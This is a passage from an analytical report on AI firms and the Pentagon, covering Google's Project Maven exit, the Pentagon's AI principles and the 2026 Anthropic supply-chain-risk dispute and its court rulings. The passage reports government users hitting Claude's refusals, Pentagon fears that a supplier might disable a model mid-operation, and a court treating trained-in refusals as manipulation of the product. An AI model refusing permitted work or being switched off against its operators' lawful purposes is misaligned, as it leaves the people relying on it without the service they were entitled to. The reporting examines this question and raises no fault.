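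Maven's supporters believed that better intelligence would save lives. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, gave some suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women from Islamic State, because he thought AI might have made a US rescue mission possible. Another member of the team blamed Google's resistance for delays and said that AI would otherwise have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten Afghan civilians, though nobody can test that claim. Kraus adds that faster targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

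Maven went on to contribute to killing, as the protesters had worried it would, but without Google's involvement. General Chris Donahue, whose corps had used Maven to support Ukraine, later agreed that it was a weapons system.

### The Pentagon's ethical principles

While Google was leaving, the Pentagon was drawing up ethical principles of its own. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, consulted experts in industry, government and universities for 15 months, starting about a month after Google published its list. The board's chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had previously run Google. It made its recommendations in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted five principles based on them in February 2020:

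- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: its staff understand the technology, and its methods are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for them.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

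The principles don't ban any type of weapon or give suppliers a veto, and the Pentagon decides whether a system complies. The Pentagon's defenders would say this is right because Congress and voters can hold it to account in a way they can't hold Google's ethics reviewers. An engineer who distrusted the Pentagon in 2018 had little reason to find the principles reassuring, because they left the same people in charge.

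The Pentagon's AI principles have had more influence than Google's list. NATO adopted a similar set in 2021, and when the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it required those weapons to be consistent with the principles. The timing suggests that the Maven dispute encouraged the Pentagon to write them, but it might have done so without the dispute. The Pentagon was setting up a central office for AI in the same month that Google announced its withdrawal, and would probably have needed some rules for using the technology.

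### How the companies came back

Google took its first large step back towards the Pentagon without having to change its AI Principles. In 2021, after a long legal dispute over its choice of Microsoft, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI and replaced it with a contract for several suppliers, as Google had wanted in 2018. In December 2022 it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of work. Google's managers told staff that the company could do much of this work without breaching the principles.

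OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still prohibited customers from using its models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to understand and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. Its example was a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It wasn't clear whether the old wording allowed this work. In December 2024 the company went further and announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones.

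Meta's case involved Llama, a model that others could download and run themselves. Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. It argued that the United States would be safer and richer if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. A few days earlier, news outlets had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool from an older version of Llama without Meta's permission. Meta had no practical way to enforce its ban in China, although the ban had stopped American agencies that respected its terms from using Llama.

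Google removed all four of its exclusions in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* said that AI had changed from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. It also cited global competition, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that the new principles promise "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and alignment with international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that Google did not explain how its products would "align with" human rights. A manager who had to refuse a weapons project under the old list could now approve it after weighing the benefits and risks.

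Google's argument about general-purpose technology has some merit. In Maven, it had adapted software for a particular military task, so it could decide whether to take on that task. A frontier model can summarise a maintenance manual or help to rank targets without any modification, so a promise not to design weapons does little to limit what customers may do with it. But this is a better argument for rewriting the exclusions than for deleting them. Google could have turned them into limits on customers, as Anthropic did with its usage policy.

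### Whether the refusal set a norm

On one reading, Google's refusal set a norm that money and rivalry with China later eroded. Google kept its exclusions for more than six years, and the dispute made it wary of defence work in general. OpenAI and Meta had also prohibited military use. All three relaxed their rules between January 2024 and February 2025, as their models became more useful to the military. Google and Meta cited international competition as part of their justification. However, there is little evidence that Google's example led OpenAI or Meta to adopt their bans, and either could have written one to protect its reputation.

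The other reading is that no norm ever existed, because the Pentagon could always find another supplier. Amazon and Microsoft worked on Maven throughout the dispute. In October 2018 Microsoft said publicly that it would keep selling its technology to the military, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, criticised technology companies that turned away from the Pentagon. Neither company seems to have seen Google's decision as an example to follow.

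This second reading describes the industry better. Maven survived because other suppliers were available, but that doesn't explain why Google gave up work it expected to become very lucrative. Google's employees forced that decision, and the promise depended on their being able to force a similar one again.

By 2026 Google's employees had much less power. Close to 600 of them signed a letter against the company's new agreement for classified work, a number that later rose to about a thousand (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google went ahead anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry. She also said Google had responded to the Maven protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. The protest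 therefore had a lasting effect on how Google managed dissent, even though the exclusions it produced are gone.

In 2026, having seen what happened to Anthropic, Google's managers could also argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms would expose the company to serious legal and business risks. They did not have this argument in 2018, when the Pentagon simply let Google leave.

### What the Pentagon learned about relying on one supplier

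Google honoured its Maven contract, its algorithms continued to work under another company, and competitors wanted the business, so Google's exit did not show the Pentagon how much damage a supplier could do by leaving. The Pentagon later used many companies for Maven and divided its cloud work among four, but the legal battle over JEDI explains the cloud decision better than anything Google did.

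At the same time, the Pentagon came to depend on Palantir for Maven's central platform. Poulson reported that in 2023 it justified buying the Maven Smart System without a competition by saying that rival products would need dozens or even hundreds of additional connections to military data. That made Palantir hard to replace, but the company wanted the work, so the Pentagon had no immediate reason to worry.

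The Pentagon then came to depend on a single frontier developer for classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to its model. The official, Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that this would never happen again (Defense One, 2026). He added that he couldn't easily have started using other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes so much work.

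Michael was talking about Anthropic. There is little sign that the Pentagon had learned the same lesson from Google's departure eight years earlier, probably because Google had been too easy to replace. The Pentagon could give Google's image-recognition software to another company to maintain, but it could not do that with Claude, because Anthropic kept the weights and trained each new version.

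## Anthropic and the Pentagon: how the 2025 agreement broke down

The Pentagon let Google leave Project Maven in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep working with the Pentagon, but it would not permit, under any contract, the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude the product from them. No American company had publicly received one before.

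### The agreement before the dispute

Both limits were in force while the two sides were still on good terms. Claude became available on classified networks through Palantir in November 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Claude Gov could analyse documents marked "Top Secret", and its usage policy included both limits from the start. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have objected to either limit when it awarded Anthropic the two-year prototype agreement in July 2025.

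The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a platform intended to give commercial models to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff. When the two sides discussed adding Claude in the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on all versions of the model, for contractors and subcontractors as well as the department. The 2025 arrangement therefore failed because the Pentagon wanted different terms, not because anyone had broken it, and a much wider deployment was an obvious time to ask for them.

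Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. From early December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and traded drafts of contract language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these private talks consistently respectful. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon runs operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

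By then Hegseth had made the Pentagon's position in these talks policy for the whole department in his memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Defense One (2026) explained that "any lawful use" meant a use of AI had to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a higher one reserved for AI.

Other parts of the memo help explain why the Pentagon had so little patience with conditions. Hegseth wanted the newest models on military networks within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that a model won't reliably do what people intend. Anthropic wanted to hold back one use until models became more reliable, which would have required the Pentagon to treat imperfect alignment as the greater risk. Hegseth also told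 managers to buy modular systems whose parts other companies could replace. If the Pentagon had already owned such systems, it could have replaced Claude much more easily.

### The Venezuela operation

In January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with the help of Claude. On 15 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the model's role. Metz writes in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that this worsened the existing tensions, because Hegseth and others argued that Anthropic was resisting military use of its technology.

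Michael later gave a similar incident as one of his reasons for the designation, writing that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations even though its terms clearly permitted that use. In a court declaration, he traced this to a comment by one unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. He didn't name the operation, but the details resemble the Venezuela report. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the operation was wrong, or had some other concern. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

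Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's terms also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. If so, the raid might have broken them, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's view that the terms allowed what Claude did. Still, the remark understandably worried the Pentagon. A supplier that asks about a raid afterwards might object before the next one, and no other frontier model was then running on the classified networks.

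### The ultimatum and the President's order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs.

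Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence may even deepen the distrust. But Hegseth was proposing to keep using Claude in the same role if he could force Anthropic to drop two clauses from a contract. That would make little sense if he believed the company was likely to sabotage the model.

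It is also unclear what Hegseth would have gained in the short term by compelling Anthropic. The Pentagon already had Claude on its networks, and Anthropic could neither see nor block what users did with it. Removing the two limits would have spared the Pentagon the risk of breaching its contract, but would not have given it any new capability. The power to compel Anthropic would have mattered more for models the company had not yet trained. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to change its terms.

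Before the deadline, the Pentagon sent Anthropic wording that appeared to accept the two limits. Amodei said it contained exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", according to PPC Land, and he regarded the concession as empty. On 26 February he published his refusal, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work.

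Negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter later that day. The letter was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement, and excluded Anthropic only from supplying national security systems. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described the recent talks as productive, but Michael replied on social media that there were no active negotiations. Amodei also apologised for a leaked note to staff in which he had attacked both OpenAI and the Pentagon. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

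Michael's email suggests that the Pentagon might have accepted some form of limit, even with Hegseth's January order in place. It also complicates the official reasons for the designation, because he was trying to sign a contract with Anthropic two days after the date of his memo on the risk it posed. In that four-page memo, dated 2 March, he wrote that a "potentially manageable" negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat. He said the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law and then asked for a role in approving operations. He said it had grown further when the company used the press to pressure the Pentagon during private talks, and again when it questioned the use of Claude. He warned that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

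### Whether a supplier's limit is a veto

The Pentagon said the dispute was about "one fundamental principle", that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement that no vendor could "insert itself into the chain of command". The argument rests on democratic accountability, since voters choose the president who commands the military but not who runs Anthropic. If one supplier can add its own limits, others can too, and a commander planning an operation would have to check the moral views of every company with software in the system.

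Michael also had a more practical worry. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. If a hundred drones attacked a base, the commander might want software built on Claude to choose targets and fire faster than people could approve each shot, which could well count as a fully autonomous weapon. The commander couldn't wait for someone to find an Anthropic executive, and should not have to guess in advance what the executive would say.

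Anthropic saw the same offer as a concession, because the contract would forbid the use outright if it had no procedure for exceptions. Amodei said his company did not want to take part in operational decisions and that its two restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas". Calling this a "veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power, since the commander could have ignored the contract and fired, with any legal dispute coming later. The Pentagon can fairly reply that it should not have to plan on breaking its contracts, and that its own lawyers would tell commanders to obey them.

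Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The veto argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to do so, but a much weaker reason to ban Claude at agencies that have no military commanders. The court gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which the ban would have stopped from using Claude to design its website.

The argument was stronger than usual in February 2026 because the Pentagon could not yet buy an equivalent for classified work. A limit set by the only supplier can stop an operation that could otherwise go ahead with another supplier's product. Amodei tried to address this by promising to keep Claude available, with the two limits still in place, for as long as a transition required. Existing work could continue, since the limits had not affected a single mission, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War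 Pete Hegseth* (2026). The Pentagon would have had to wait for other suppliers only for the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

Pentagon officials insisted that they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, but they would not put that in the contract. Anthropic was risking a large part of its business for limits that nobody had run into. Both were thinking about the future. Anthropic's concern was that officials' current plans would not bind their successors, while a contract might. The Pentagon expected AI to take on far more military work and did not want the first major supplier to establish that companies could write exceptions into their contracts.

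### Surveillance that the law permits

The Pentagon held that the law already protects Americans from unlawful surveillance, so a contract did not need to add protections. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, answered that the law has a large gap. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing, and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could combine these records for almost everyone.

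Anthropic also had a technical concern. It thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An analyst could then break the law by accident while making what looked like a legitimate request.

This is Anthropic's best argument, because it shows that a promise to obey the law would not have prevented what the company feared. But it also supports the Pentagon's best reply, which is that a company that prohibits agencies from buying such data is imposing a rule that elected legislators have so far declined to make. Congress knows about the purchases, and members of both parties have objected, but the practice is still legal. In an interview on 28 February, Amodei himself called on Congress to set the rules (The Singju Post, 2026).

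The two sides disagreed about what should happen until Congress acts. The Pentagon held that it may do whatever Congress has not forbidden. That is how the law normally works, but the law does not normally require a private company to help either. If a developer declines to analyse the location records of millions of Americans, the government can still do so with its own staff or another company's model. The refusal can at most delay the analysis, and only while the other models are worse or their developers have similar limits.

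### Weapons that models cannot yet run reliably

Amodei argued that current frontier models are too unreliable to select and attack targets by themselves, and that they lack the judgement of trained troops. A mistake could kill American soldiers as well as civilians. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He described the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

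Anthropic is well placed to make this claim because it trains Claude and studies how it fails. Any company selling a weapon component might warn that the component is not ready. The Pentagon, however, knows the missions, tests each model before using it, and has its own directive on autonomous weapons. It must also weigh the danger of lacking a weapon that an enemy might have. A manufacturer's warning is useful evidence in deciding whether to use a weapon, but the Pentagon would say that the decision belongs to the people responsible for winning the war.

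Neither side gave the other much assurance about the future. Amodei did not say what a future model would have to demonstrate before he would drop the red line, so the Pentagon could not tell whether it was agreeing to a delay or a permanent ban. The Pentagon could change its own directive at any time, and in June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

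This part of the dispute looks easier to settle than the part about surveillance. The two sides could have agreed to lift the limit once a model passed certain tests, and the joint research Amodei proposed might have produced those tests. Better evidence about Claude would not have helped settle the surveillance dispute, because a more capable model would make the problem worse.

### How little the red lines excluded

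The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the President's order, and continued to use Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites several news reports that Claude was still Central Command's main AI tool and that it helped Maven's users assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Anthropic did not object to these uses. On 5 March, Amodei said his priority was to make sure American forces kept the tools they needed during major combat operations, and he offered Claude at nominal cost, with engineers to support it.

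On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes a June interview in which Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he did not know whether Claude had been used in it, but that this type of use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

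His answer shows how much depended on the words "fully autonomous." The red line depended on whether a person approved the attack, but it set no standard for how carefully that person had to check the model's suggestion or how many suggestions they could approve in an hour. Using a platform that runs Claude, the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate does not prove that anyone rushed, since many people could have been reviewing targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them weeks earlier, but Anthropic would not have known if anyone had.

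Anthropic's best-known statement of principles did not apply in full either. In its 79-page "constitution", published in January 2026, Anthropic set out the values it wants Claude to have and told the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern military deployments and that only the contract constrained the Pentagon, but Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility that its military models share some of the same training. Either way, Anthropic had not promised that Claude would refuse an order from the Pentagon as it might refuse a request from the public.

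Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The company's conduct during the war does not support that accusation. It supplied a model for choosing targets, had no access to the results, and defended the arrangement after a strike that killed schoolchildren. This record may also be uncomfortable for people who admired Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon.

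### Removing Claude

On 5 March a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks. The memo also applied the ban to the department's contractors. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products. Vincent reports that the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier, and that Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of September. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

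Missing the deadline by a few weeks is reasonable for a department that was using Claude in a war while trying to remove it. The Pentagon also seems to have removed Claude from Maven, where it was most deeply embedded, well before the deadline. But for more than six months the Pentagon relied on a company that it had formally judged too dangerous to supply its national security systems. Officials could say that removing Claude suddenly would have been even more dangerous, and this may be true. Still, their continued reliance on Claude suggests that they did not expect Anthropic to sabotage it during the war.

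Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the President's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". These agencies probably used Claude mostly as a general assistant, which is easier to replace than a model that other software depends on. At the National Nuclear Security Administration, where Anthropic's models were part of funded projects, teams had to pause work.

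The Pentagon's loss of capability is harder to measure. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but mainly blamed GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept users from building agents or connecting a model to their email. Neither comment is a fair comparison of the models. And if Michael was right that the Pentagon should never have relied on one vendor, some of the switching cost was money it should already have spent on connecting other models.

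### The commercial damage

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a contract with a $200 million ceiling. Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, are also defence contractors. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

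Anthropic made those forecasts to win a lawsuit, and it assumed that every measure would take full effect. In late March, a court blocked the measures it was reviewing. Some large contractors had also reacted calmly. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one model. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. Smaller companies may have had a harder time. Trade associations told the court that their members were losing contracts and having to rebuild products that contained Claude, without clear guidance on which uses the government had banned.

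Anthropic also gained customers, and said more than a million people signed up for Claude each day in the first week of March. Claude became the most popular AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attribute this to people siding with Anthropic's moral stance. Some new users may just have heard of Claude for the first time, and sign-ups for a free app do not replace a defence contractor's spending.

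A group of former defence and intelligence officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, warned Congress that the designation "sets a dangerous precedent". The designation's effect on other developers probably depends on how they make their money. A company with millions of consumers could conclude from Anthropic's experience that it would survive a fight with the Pentagon, but a start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its customers in a week, before a judge could consider its complaint.

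## The court rulings on the supply chain risk designation

Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, and they ruled differently. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain. The rulings could differ because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each court considered a different one.

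### The two statutes

In his determination of 3 March, Hegseth cited 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier without the usual process for barring a contractor from government work.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces | Information technology that agencies use, and the data on it |
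| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Findings in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
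| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To the supplier, which can respond before the decision unless the matter is urgent |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry would expose the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The secretary does not have to warn the supplier, and most of the safeguards are inside the government. He must consult procurement officials and explain his decision to Congress, and the Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

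Section 4713 applies more broadly but, as written, gives the supplier more protection. An agency head can delay notifying the supplier if "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then do so as soon as practicable. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the statute as rarely used, so the judges had little case law to guide them.

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. On 9 March it filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit and a lawsuit in California. The lawsuit challenged the section 3252 designation, the President's order that all agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

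### The California rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction blocking all three measures. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask it to suspend the injunction. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August Lin made her decision final. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay because the government had already been under the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

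Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech substantially motivated the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

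Government lawyers said that the dispute concerned a contract, not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had been arguing in public about how the government should use frontier AI, and that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern. As evidence of motive, she quoted Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memo, which cited the company's hostility "through the press".

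The government's fallback argument was better: the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin rejected this too, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years and had not mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government's lawyers had also said that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

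That last inference is open to doubt, because Hegseth had told Anthropic in his ultimatum that it could avoid the designation by accepting "all lawful uses". If he meant it, Anthropic's refusal mattered more to the decision than the publicity did.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the government acted. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". She read that case as requiring notice and a chance to rebut the unclassified evidence, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. A hearing could have made a difference, because Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and by August the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could do so.

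Finally, Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation broke the statute and was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not properly reasoned. In her view, Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with covert attacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later his second declaration discussed only the risk from model updates.

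An obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that this would not deal with Claude inside subcontractors' products, a serious point because the model reached the Pentagon mainly through other companies. But Lin noted that this argument was not in Michael's memo, and that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to restrict subcontractors. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

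Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protected the company's right to compete for government work and to sell to defence contractors, but did not require the Pentagon to accept its terms.

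### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had less success in Washington from the start. In March it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the case, but the judges refused on 8 April. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

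At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). On 3 June, Hegseth declined to reconsider the exclusion. Anthropic then filed a second petition against that decision, and the court joined the two cases as Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

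Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. His reading of section 4713 turns on a few ordinary words:

1. The risk can come from "any person", so a loyal American company can pose it.
2. To "manipulate" a product means to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it. The word does not imply deceit.
3. To "deny" a function means "to decline to grant or allow" it.
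4. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. It therefore manipulates the product in a way that denies the user a function, and this creates the risk that the statute describes.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him explaining that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

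Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own account of how it makes Claude. The D.C. Circuit cited the company's statements that it builds safety into the model itself and trains Claude on its constitution. The court also relied on refusals that government users had encountered, and on an Anthropic executive's question about an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

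This evidence bears more on Anthropic's general methods than on Claude Gov, the model on the Pentagon's networks. The known refusals came from the ordinary commercial version, the published constitution covers general-access models, and the two limits in dispute were only contract terms. None of it shows that Claude Gov had ever refused a military task because of those limits.

Katsas answered that the Pentagon also has to think about future models. It "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", he wrote, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Lin had considered the same worry and found it less pressing, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first. But testing only partly addresses this worry, because if a new Claude failed, the Pentagon would have to keep using an old version while its adversaries moved ahead, or switch suppliers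 in a hurry.

The majority ruled that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of using less intrusive measures, and that he did not have to examine every way each contractor might use Claude. The judges also did not object to the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to change his mind. The judges considered any earlier mistake harmless because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge".

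That reasoning leaves the right to advance notice with little force. An official who has announced a decision and begun to carry it out has reasons not to reverse it, so his later refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done had he known the same facts beforehand. Lin made a similar point about section 3252, writing that Hegseth, though committed to his course, might have changed his mind if he had known more.

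The majority dealt with the First Amendment briefly. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology". The two courts disagreed partly because they considered different speech. Lin focused on Anthropic's public statements about its dispute with the Pentagon, which are much easier to connect to the designation than its general support for regulation.

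### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought Katsas had read "manipulate" in isolation. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, so she took it to mean a similar kind of act, one that is intentionally subversive and carried out by deception. She also thought the law's history suggested that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind, and concluded that it had not been worried about "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

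The majority has some good replies based on the text. In 2010 Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert", and in 2018 it wrote "any person" and "manipulate", which looks like a deliberate choice of broader words. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and the adverb would be redundant if every verb already implied malice.

Henderson's argument about the consequences is stronger. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a company that can enforce limits on its product is "not only a risk but a certainty". Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers on its classified service, so it has more power than Anthropic to block a request as it happens. If all these companies meet the definition, it no longer helps to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The distinction then depends on the findings about necessity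 and less intrusive measures, and the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both.

### How both outcomes can stand

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that statute has a narrower definition than section 4713. Her ruling did not control the court's reading of section 4713, and the court had no power to overturn her ruling.

| Measure | Position after both rulings |
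|---|---|
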